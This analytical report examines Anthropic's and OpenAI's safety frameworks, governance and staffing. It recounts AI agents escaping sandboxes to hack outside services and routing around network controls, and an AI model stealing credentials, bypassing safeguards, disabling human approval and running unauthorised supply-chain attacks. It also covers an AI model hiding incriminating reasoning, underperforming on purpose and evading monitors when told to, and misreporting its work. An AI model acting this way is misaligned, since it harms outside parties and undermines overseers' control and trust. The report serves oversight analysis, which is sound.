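Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3 and is enthusiastic about the roadmap, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. The rushed tests of 2024 partly support this claim. A company that has to meet every date regardless of what it learns may finish a project that no longer matters and delay a more urgent one.

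The May 2026 change looks like sound reprioritising in several ways. Anthropic announced it ten days before the original deadline, named the work that would get the resources, and gave a new date, which it says it met. It also gave a technical reason for doubting the delayed project's value. After some initial discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within the one or two years in which it thought powerful AI might be developed.

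The outlook seemed more hopeful by October, when Anthropic said it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future and had begun using some of the necessary controls. The delayed project was therefore more useful than the company had expected in May. The delay wasn't necessarily a mistake, because Anthropic may have been right that other security work was more valuable at the time.

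Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was right to move resources to its "leveling up" goal. The move was meant to speed up the work, but the goal's date is still 1 July 2027, and the public log gives no measure of progress. In October, Anthropic added data-centre security and the security of its computing platform to the goal. It kept the same date, which could mean that the original work is ahead of schedule or that the goal has become harder to meet. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of the improvements on its list, so it could leave out some of the hardest and still claim success.

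### Will the goals be met by early 2027?

Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It expects to have achieved most of its goals by then, and lists the moonshot projects, the method for finding jailbreaks, automated investigations, the policy proposals, "eyes on everything", and systematic checks of alignment. Anthropic says it has finished three of these six. Two more are due on 1 January, and the alignment checks are ongoing with no deadline, so it could achieve "most" of the list on time.

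The "leveling up" goal is missing from that list, even though it is the one meant to harden the company's systems against theft of its weights and interference with training. If the capability arrived on 1 January 2027 and Anthropic met this goal on its due date, the safeguards would come six months after the capability. Anthropic has not said how likely an arrival in early 2027 is, and "plausible" could mean 5% or 40%. If the capability were equally likely to arrive at any time in the two years from January 2027, the chance of it arriving before July 2027 would be 25%.

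The capability may already have arrived. Anthropic's threshold would be met if automated research doubled the company's pace of progress, and METR could not rule out such a doubling for October 2026. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic's own evidence has also become less reassuring. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but less confidently, partly because models had become too good at its best tests, according to ai.rud.is. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, recounts that an internal model known as Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of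 how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview.

Of the goals due in January, "eyes on everything" may matter most for automated research. Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development, with AI checking them for signs of theft, sabotage or misbehaving models. thezvi describes an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A working system ought to catch such incidents much sooner. But Anthropic's goal for January is only to be "moving toward" this system, which it expects to have in place by the time research is automated.

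Anthropic could meet every goal on time and still fall short of what it thinks safety requires. For automated research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's fourth level, which is meant to protect against leading state hackers. Williams and Freund note that this standard now appears only in the industry recommendations, so Anthropic has not committed to reaching it on its own. thezvi's more basic objection is that the planned measures guard against misuse and some forms of bad behaviour, but not against the rapid growth in capability that automated research could cause. The roadmap can therefore show whether Anthropic is on time with its planned safeguards, but finishing them before the capabilities arrive would not necessarily make the company ready.

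### OpenAI's dates for automating research

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal, by its own measurements.

The later goal is very close to OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, so if the company meets it on schedule, it will probably reach Critical by March 2028. Yet its Preparedness Framework sets no date for specifying the safeguards required at Critical, or for the preparation expected at High.

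Tying safeguards to capability thresholds is useful because the safeguards fall due sooner if the capability arrives sooner. But this works only if the company starts building them early enough, and a public target date makes it easier to calculate when to start. OpenAI's research target is March 2028, so it would have to begin work on a safeguard that takes 18 months by September 2026. The company may miss the target, but it is spending money to meet it and can hardly plan its safeguards as if it will fail.

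### How to plan with poor forecasts

Anthropic's earliest plausible date and OpenAI's target are more than a year apart. Some of the gap exists because the two dates describe different things. Anthropic's is an early possibility rather than a target, and its threshold could be met by a large acceleration without full automation. But people also disagree about how much AI is already speeding up research. thezvi cites AI models' estimates of how much Claude Opus 4.6 would have accelerated AI progress. Claude Opus 4.6's own estimate was about 9% and GPT-5.4-Pro's was about 30%, while thezvi expected the true figure to be higher. If estimates of a present effect can differ by a factor of three, a precise date for a doubling deserves little confidence.

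Simple extrapolations have recently predicted both too little progress and too much. Extending the old trend in Anthropic's index past October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the gain that METR found, while extrapolations of METR's chart overshot the growth in Naam's data from OpenAI. The two companies use different measures, so both findings could be right. A developer that relied on either trend alone could still badly misjudge when it needed a safeguard.

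thezvi wants future Risk Reports to project the risks from coming models and show where safety work is on pace and where it is behind. Companies could make these forecasts easier to check by giving a range of finishing dates for each important safeguard and a range of arrival dates for each capability, with probabilities attached. Readers could then estimate the chance that a capability will arrive before its safeguard is finished and, after a few reports, see whether the company's ranges had been too narrow.

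Even with better forecasts, a capability could arrive before its safeguards are ready. In the 24-month example, the safeguards would have to be finished within 2.4 months to keep the chance of being late to 10%. Planning can't fit a 12-month project into that time, so the developer also has to be willing to delay using the model. A developer that waits for the safeguards before using a dangerous capability loses time and money if the capability arrives early, but doesn't leave it unprotected. For this to work, the delay has to apply to staff as well as customers, and the model's weights have to be secure in the meantime.

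thezvi objects that version 3 of Anthropic's policy has no such gate before deployment, and worries that the company will no longer maintain the practical ability to pause. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. In August it said that it did not plan to release Model 2, but its staff would continue to use it. There could be several reasons for that decision, not all of them about safety. Whatever the reason, it gives Anthropic more time to prepare for malicious customers, but no extra time to finish the safeguards it needs for a model already at work inside the company.

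## Who assesses readiness inside a company

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides whether to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. Testers, safety advisers and directors also take part, with very different powers.

### One decision at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model in three weeks, and automated tests suggest that it has reached the High threshold in cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group reads the Capabilities Report, concludes that the model has reached the threshold, and then reads the Safeguards Report.

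Suppose the group isn't satisfied and wants outside experts to attack the safeguards for six weeks. It can ask for this, but it can't hold up the release. OpenAI's framework lets the company's leadership decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive could wait the six weeks or offer the model to fewer customers. Releasing it on schedule would comply with the framework only if the existing safeguards were sufficient, but the chief executive also has the final say on whether they are.

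The leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. It could therefore replace an adviser who kept recommending delays when their term ended, without formally overruling them. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The group's advice still has some influence because OpenAI must document the group's decisions and reasoning, so directors could later read about a warning that the chief executive ignored.

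Those directors sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the framework sets no deadline for telling the committee about a disagreement, so in this example the directors might hear about the six-week request only after the release. They could still have the model withdrawn, but someone might already have misused it.

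| Who | Power over a release | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | Report results and their limitations | Their own tests |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards; can't block | Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report and other relevant material |
| Chief executive or delegate | Makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk | The group's recommendation and reasons |
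| Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions; can delay a release along with the full board, by OpenAI's 2024 account | Any reports it requires from the leadership |
| Full board | Can reverse a decision or order a different course | Not specified separately from the committee |
| Other employees | Can raise concerns about breaches or implementation | On request, a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive information |

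The last row matters because employees who ask for the group's recommendation could discover that the leadership had released a model against its advice. The public might not find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but does not specifically promise to publish the group's recommendation.

The advisory group can also recommend longer-term changes or investments that forecasts suggest upcoming models will need. This is the closest the procedure comes to assessing readiness in advance, but the leadership decides whether to pay for the work.

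### Decisions before release

The framework's procedure is clearest for deployments. For safety reviews at earlier stages, OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee. The word "may" leaves unclear which decisions about training or internal use reach either body.

OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs would let any one of the senior leaders reviewing a safety case veto the run. This would give some of them more power than they have over a release, which they can only advise against. The greater uncertainty during training may justify some difference, but if the company found that individual vetoes worked for training, it would be strange for it to think they couldn't work for releases.

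The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. If the case goes far enough, it could reveal who approved the July tests and what they knew, which the framework's list of roles doesn't show.

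New laws have added more responsibilities. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, one subsidiary is responsible for complying with California's rules and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, with the European Union's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for European purposes. OpenAI must also write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning. The document refers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who approves a deployment.

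### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the job

Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. That October, the company made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone that senior can probably challenge the chief executive more easily than a mid-level safety manager could, but he also has a large stake in the company's success. Before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards, the two had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's framework lacks this requirement, which is useful because the directors hear about the decision while they can still prevent the release.

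The trust has influence mainly through its power to choose some of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. The 2024 policy did not give it a veto over individual models, but changes to the rules needed the board's approval, after the board had consulted the trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends whether to adopt a proposed change to the framework, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, though the board can reverse the decision. The same person can therefore decide what the rule is and whether a model meets it. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy relies more on published plans and reports.

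Google DeepMind's framework requires a corporate governance body to approve the safety case before the company goes ahead. On paper, this is a stronger check than OpenAI's committee, which only advises. How much stronger depends on who sits on the body and whether Google's executives can replace them. The February 2025 version of the framework included Google DeepMind's own AGI Safety Council among its examples of such bodies, so the approval may come from people who work for the company that wants to release the model.

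### The teams OpenAI created and dissolved

The people who prepare the evidence have even less formal power than the advisers, but the quality of their work limits how good a decision can be. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its staff in this role.

In late 2023, OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division with three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Superalignment on aligning future systems more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of new models. The first Preparedness Framework formally established the Preparedness group and the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

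OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would integrate the work more deeply into the rest of its research. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power. In October 2024, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left.

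In February 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that the company had given the members other roles and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". Achiam had left OpenAI by August.

The Preparedness team outlasted the others, but its leaders kept changing. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, who had set up the team, in 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had moved to a new role by April 2025. Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic to lead the team in February 2026, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. At least three people had led the team in under three years. That turnover would make it hard to carry out a safeguard project lasting 12 or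 18 months, even if the team itself had stayed the same.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

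OpenAI then denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin points out that in both accounts, OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff. The dispute is mostly about whether those staff still count as a team.

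The change wouldn't have breached OpenAI's rules in either case, because the second version of its Preparedness Framework assigns duties to the advisory group, the leadership and the head of the safety organisation, but none to a Preparedness team. OpenAI could therefore break up the team without amending the framework.

The departures may matter more than the dispute over the word "team", because a company can reassign a responsibility in a day but needs much longer to replace someone who remembers why an earlier test failed. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety, left at around this time, as did Achiam and the ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Scandinaro stayed to work on AI that improves itself.

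### One team or specialists in many teams

The main argument for a separate team is independence. If a biologist works for a manager whose job is to release a product in June, a finding that would delay it until September is awkward for both of them. A biologist in a separate team has less to lose by reporting it.

A separate team can also look at all the risks together. Suppose that three specialists each accept a 2% chance of severe harm from a model, in three different areas. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such harm is

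1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

Each specialist may have made a defensible decision, but nobody has decided that 5.9% is acceptable. Risks can also interact. A model that is good at hacking might disable the monitors that the biology specialist relies on, and the cybersecurity specialist may not know how much the biology safeguards depend on them.

The case for spreading specialists around the company is that they know more about the models and can influence them sooner. A separate team may first see a model when it is almost finished and it is too late for the easiest remedies, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Someone who works with the training team can suggest such remedies months earlier. Product engineers may also take more notice of a colleague who understands their system than of an outsider who raises objections at the end.

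The July attack is some evidence against relying on a separate team, since OpenAI still had its Preparedness team when it ran those tests with its misalignment monitors off. A dedicated team helps little if it doesn't control the systems that fail or doesn't know that a safeguard is off.

The two approaches are compatible. Specialists could design the tests and safeguards while a small central group adds up the risks and reports to someone who isn't responsible for a launch. The central group would also need to make forecasts. OpenAI (2025) described the Preparedness team's job as identifying, forecasting and quantifying frontier capabilities and potential catastrophic risks. Forecasting seems the easiest of these to neglect after a reorganisation, because a release forces a company to test the model but not to estimate what the model after next will need. The Safety Advisory Group could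 do this, although its members are company leaders who presumably have other work.

### Telling a reorganisation from a loss of capacity

After a reorganisation, every important task should have an owner. OpenAI says it has research leaders for the three capabilities its framework tracks most closely, but its statement did not name anyone responsible for the framework's research categories, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests or undermine their safeguards. These dangers cut across the three capabilities, so they are the most likely to be left without a specialist responsible for them. OpenAI may well have assigned them to someone, and it could settle the question by publishing a list of who is responsible for each category.

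Staff numbers would help, but OpenAI's statement included none. The best-known figure is old and comes from a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Even an accurate total can be misleading. If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, had 40 safety staff and transferred 100 product engineers to safety, its total would rise to 140. The engineers could soon help build monitors and access controls, but few of them could design a biology test, and Larkfield might move them back before the next launch. Staff numbers would therefore be more useful if companies also reported what the staff do and how long they have been doing it.

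Computing power is easier to count, provided the company says what the figure is a share of. Superalignment's 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's total had since grown tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also reported the 20% for monitoring, but none of that goes to research that might make the next generation of models safer. A company could truthfully report both figures while devoting very little to that research.

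The power to block a release is the hardest to judge from outside. The framework gave Preparedness no veto, so breaking up the team took away no formal power. The breakup could still have reduced informal influence, since a chief executive may find it harder to ignore the head of a well-known team than three specialists who each see part of the problem. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how often the advisory group recommended a delay and how often the leadership overruled it, though a year with no recommended delays could mean either that every model was ready or that the group had stopped objecting.

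One encouraging sign is that OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity about a month after the reported breakup. The company could evidently still reach an inconvenient conclusion about its own model, at least in the area where July's attack had made the danger hardest to ignore.

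## How OpenAI's rules worked when Astra reached the Critical level

OpenAI wrote its rules for Critical models in April 2025, when it had no such model. They first mattered in August 2026, when tests showed how good Astra was at hacking. By then OpenAI was already repairing its research systems after a serious incident with other models, so it is sometimes hard to tell which of its decisions came from the rules and which from the incident.

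### The July break-in

The incident began with a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's agents, models that use tools to work through a task on their own, escaped from the environment meant to isolate them. They then broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

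Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products at the time of the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. If that is right, the company already had adequate protection against this kind of attack but had not applied it to its own tests.

OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

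### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent in training, testing and use.

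OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not said when it originally meant to release the model.

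On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, partly to study how the models behaved and check that the new safeguards worked. Some of Astra's training and testing already met the new requirements, but a significant number of jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research first in the queue. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not go ahead with a job until it met the requirements, however long that took.

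OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. Four days later it designated Astra as Critical.

OpenAI published some of the evidence for that decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. Because Astra's training data might have included some of those flaws, OpenAI built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It wrote one attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

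One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to write attacks for "many" hardened systems, but the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. The security company Irregular also gave Astra real attack tasks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did substantially better than the comparison model on the easy, medium and hard tasks, but that neither model solved any in the top tier, called Elite. OpenAI may have had stronger evidence than it published, but a company that wanted to keep its model at High could have cited these results.

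### OpenAI's evidence that Astra was safe to release

OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It had identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm: a malicious user could direct it to do so, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI's main evidence of protection against malicious users was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used known tricks for getting round refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still left about one attempt in twelve for other safeguards to stop. Those safeguards included filters, closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, and a restriction of the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI was still running a new wave of automated attacks on the safeguards on 1 September, the day it declared them sufficient. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)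 listed new rounds of such attacks among the evidence for release.

To test whether Astra would misbehave on its own, OpenAI recreated the temptation from July. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some impossible, and surrounded them with "honeypots", tempting targets that a model can reach only by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the honeypots in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. In another test, an automated reviewer had just blocked an action by the model. The model could stop, look for a safer method, try much the same thing again, or exploit a weakness in the setup to bypass the reviewer. Astra never tried to bypass it.

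A score of zero is not conclusive. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many honeypot tests it had run. If it ran 100, seeing no attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The strength of this evidence also depends on how closely the tests resembled Astra's training, since a model can learn to behave well in one kind of situation without behaving well in general. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which tests it had built after training and how the honeypots related to the training. It added that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings.

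OpenAI's largest test replayed more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that monitors raised 34 of the more serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the flagged cases, Astra had extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages, altered a script to get round a safeguard on a live system, and switched off the requirement for a person to approve each action. It also searched for credentials more often than Sol did, despite having fewer flags in total. At Astra's rate of about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, 10,000 such tasks a day would produce about six flags daily, so OpenAI still needed monitors that could catch such actions.

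But Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI reported that the model had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could underperform without detection when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when they asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. These tests show what Astra can do when someone instructs it to hide, and OpenAI's other tests suggested that it was less inclined than its predecessor to break rules. Still, monitoring, the safeguard meant to catch failures of alignment, had become weaker in the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI deserves credit for putting this in its short summary of the release, where readers would see it.

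### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a less reassuring result on 28 September. It found that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In such attacks, an attacker tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. The rates were 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

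The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. The targets were outside the model's assigned task and existed only in a simulation. The result is therefore little evidence of how often Astra would attack anyone when used by paying customers, but it is some evidence of what the model tends to do when nothing stops it, which OpenAI's honeypots were also meant to measure.

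Astra looked far better than its predecessor on the honeypots but more than four times worse in the British simulation. Both results could be accurate. OpenAI modelled its test on the July incident and had concentrated on teaching Astra to respect security restrictions, so the model may have learned to avoid the kind of target it attacked in July without learning to leave other people's software alone. Or Astra may have attempted more because it was more capable. Either explanation weakens the claim in OpenAI's September announcement that Astra was its "most aligned model to date", which seems to be true in some situations but false in at least one important one.

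### The September escape

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs was trying to identify the writer of a blog post from a set of clues. The agent was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed which public test the question came from, downloaded that test from the stored copy and looked for the answer there. That failed too, so it tried to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct request, but the agent found a misconfigured service it could pass messages through. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked about ways to reach more of the internet.

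The harm was slight, and the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes. But the run did not stop automatically, as it should have, and staff were confused about whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, that was about five times OpenAI's 30-minute limit.

OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first assumption was false. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for further gaps. Kahn (2026) observed in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after July were insufficient. IT之家, citing OpenAI's account of 18 November, reported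 that the halt to training and testing lasted 11 days.

OpenAI also decided never to resume training that model. It mentioned the scoring system because training had already been penalising this behaviour correctly and the agent did it anyway, so a developer cannot fix the problem just by correcting a mistaken reward.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had released less than a month before. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had become worse in two respects. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

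OpenAI said its decision not to release the model was separate from its recent pause in training other models. It hoped to reuse the base model for further reinforcement learning, so most of what it had spent was not lost. Sam Altman said on television that the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. thezvi welcomed the decision and the fact that OpenAI had publicized it prominently.

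In the November account, OpenAI presented the September pause and the withheld model as examples of how it paces its work. It said its new requirements slowed releases but gave it more confidence in going ahead.

### Which work stopped

| Work | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or might reach the internet | Immediately after the July incident | One job at a time, some of them quickly |
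| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | For two weeks after the July incident | By 18 August, on a smaller scale |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | 7 August | As each job moved to more secure systems; many were still waiting on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |
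| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | No date given |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | After the 20 September incident | Training and testing after 11 days |

Some work on Astra continued throughout August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described the same division between jobs that met the new standards and jobs that were on hold until they did. The broadest stop came in late September, after an escape. By then Astra had been at the Critical level for weeks and was already on sale.

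### Comparing OpenAI's conduct with its rules

For a Critical model in cybersecurity, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when this requirement took effect and what counts as specifying those safeguards and controls.

If the instruction to halt took effect on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical, the company did not fully follow it, because it stopped only the work that fell short of its new security requirements. If the instruction took effect with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI had already written new requirements for the security of its training systems and could argue that it no longer had a reason to halt. It had restarted its largest run four days before the designation. Nothing suggests that OpenAI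 timed the designation to avoid a halt. But under these rules the company decides when a model officially becomes Critical, so it can avoid a halt by finishing its new requirements first.

The closest OpenAI came to publishing a Critical standard was a passage on safeguards for critical capabilities in its 1 September announcement. It said the safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking hardened systems with Astra, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These are aims, and OpenAI published nothing for Critical as detailed as the practices and tests that the framework lists for High. It may have a detailed internal standard. If an internal document is enough to satisfy the rule, OpenAI may have finished it between 7 and 28 August, and so kept to the rule at least from 28 August. But the standard still did not exist in early November if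 it had to be part of the framework, and in that case the halt should have lasted more than two months.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the rewrite as under way in August, but the announcement of 1 September still linked to the April 2025 version, and no new version had appeared by 9 November.

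"Expect" is weaker than "will", so this was a missed expectation, not a breach. It is also the clearest finding in the comparison, because it requires no judgement about how dangerous Astra was. OpenAI had almost sixteen months between writing the sentence and announcing that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI also promises in the framework to review at least once a year whether it is still sufficient. It may have done so in the spring of 2026 and decided to change nothing, but if so, it overlooked the most obvious gap in the document.

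The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. Astra had these safeguards from 7 August. In the weeks before, Astra was already in development, and OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every use of its models with tools. OpenAI would have broken the rule in those weeks only if it had forecast that Astra would reach Critical and carried on as before. OpenAI has said that the evidence emerged over a few days in early August, and it has not published any earlier forecast. If it made no such forecast, it complied with the rule because it failed to foresee that Astra would reach Critical.

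OpenAI did better on the clauses about release. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and a public account of the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. OpenAI published all of these, including some results that made Astra look worse, and it let outsiders test the model. In its announcements of 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI did not mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, but the framework does not require it to.

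### Costly delays or late safeguards?

These months can be seen as a success for the rules. OpenAI gave its own model its most severe rating, on evidence that was open to some dispute, and accepted the restrictions that followed. It held back its largest training run and spent heavily on engineering that made no model more capable. In September it stopped work on its most capable models over an escape that had done almost no damage, and a week later it gave up a release. The company has said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Detection also improved. In July OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents were behind an attack the victim had already made public, while in September its own monitors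 noticed an escape within minutes.

The framework was only partly responsible for this. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and might well have happened even if Astra had been no better at hacking than its predecessor. The September halt followed the failure of a safety case, which the 2025 framework does not require for training. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception and overreach, and Altman's remarks suggest that it might have been a poor product in any case. The decisions that clearly came from the framework were narrower, and although they were real constraints, they did not stop any model. OpenAI imposed security requirements on Astra on 7 August, extended monitoring to everything Astra did with tools, and strengthened its protections at release.

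The less favourable reading is that OpenAI designed its safeguards only after the capability had arrived, and that this caused the delays. Its announcements support much of this reading. The stronger isolation, wider monitoring, encryption and higher bar for training all date from July 2026 or later. When Astra reached the Critical level, there was no written standard to hold it to, unlike in July 2025, when ChatGPT agent was rated High for biology. The framework had set out what High would require in April 2025, and OpenAI described its preparations that June, as its models were approaching the threshold.

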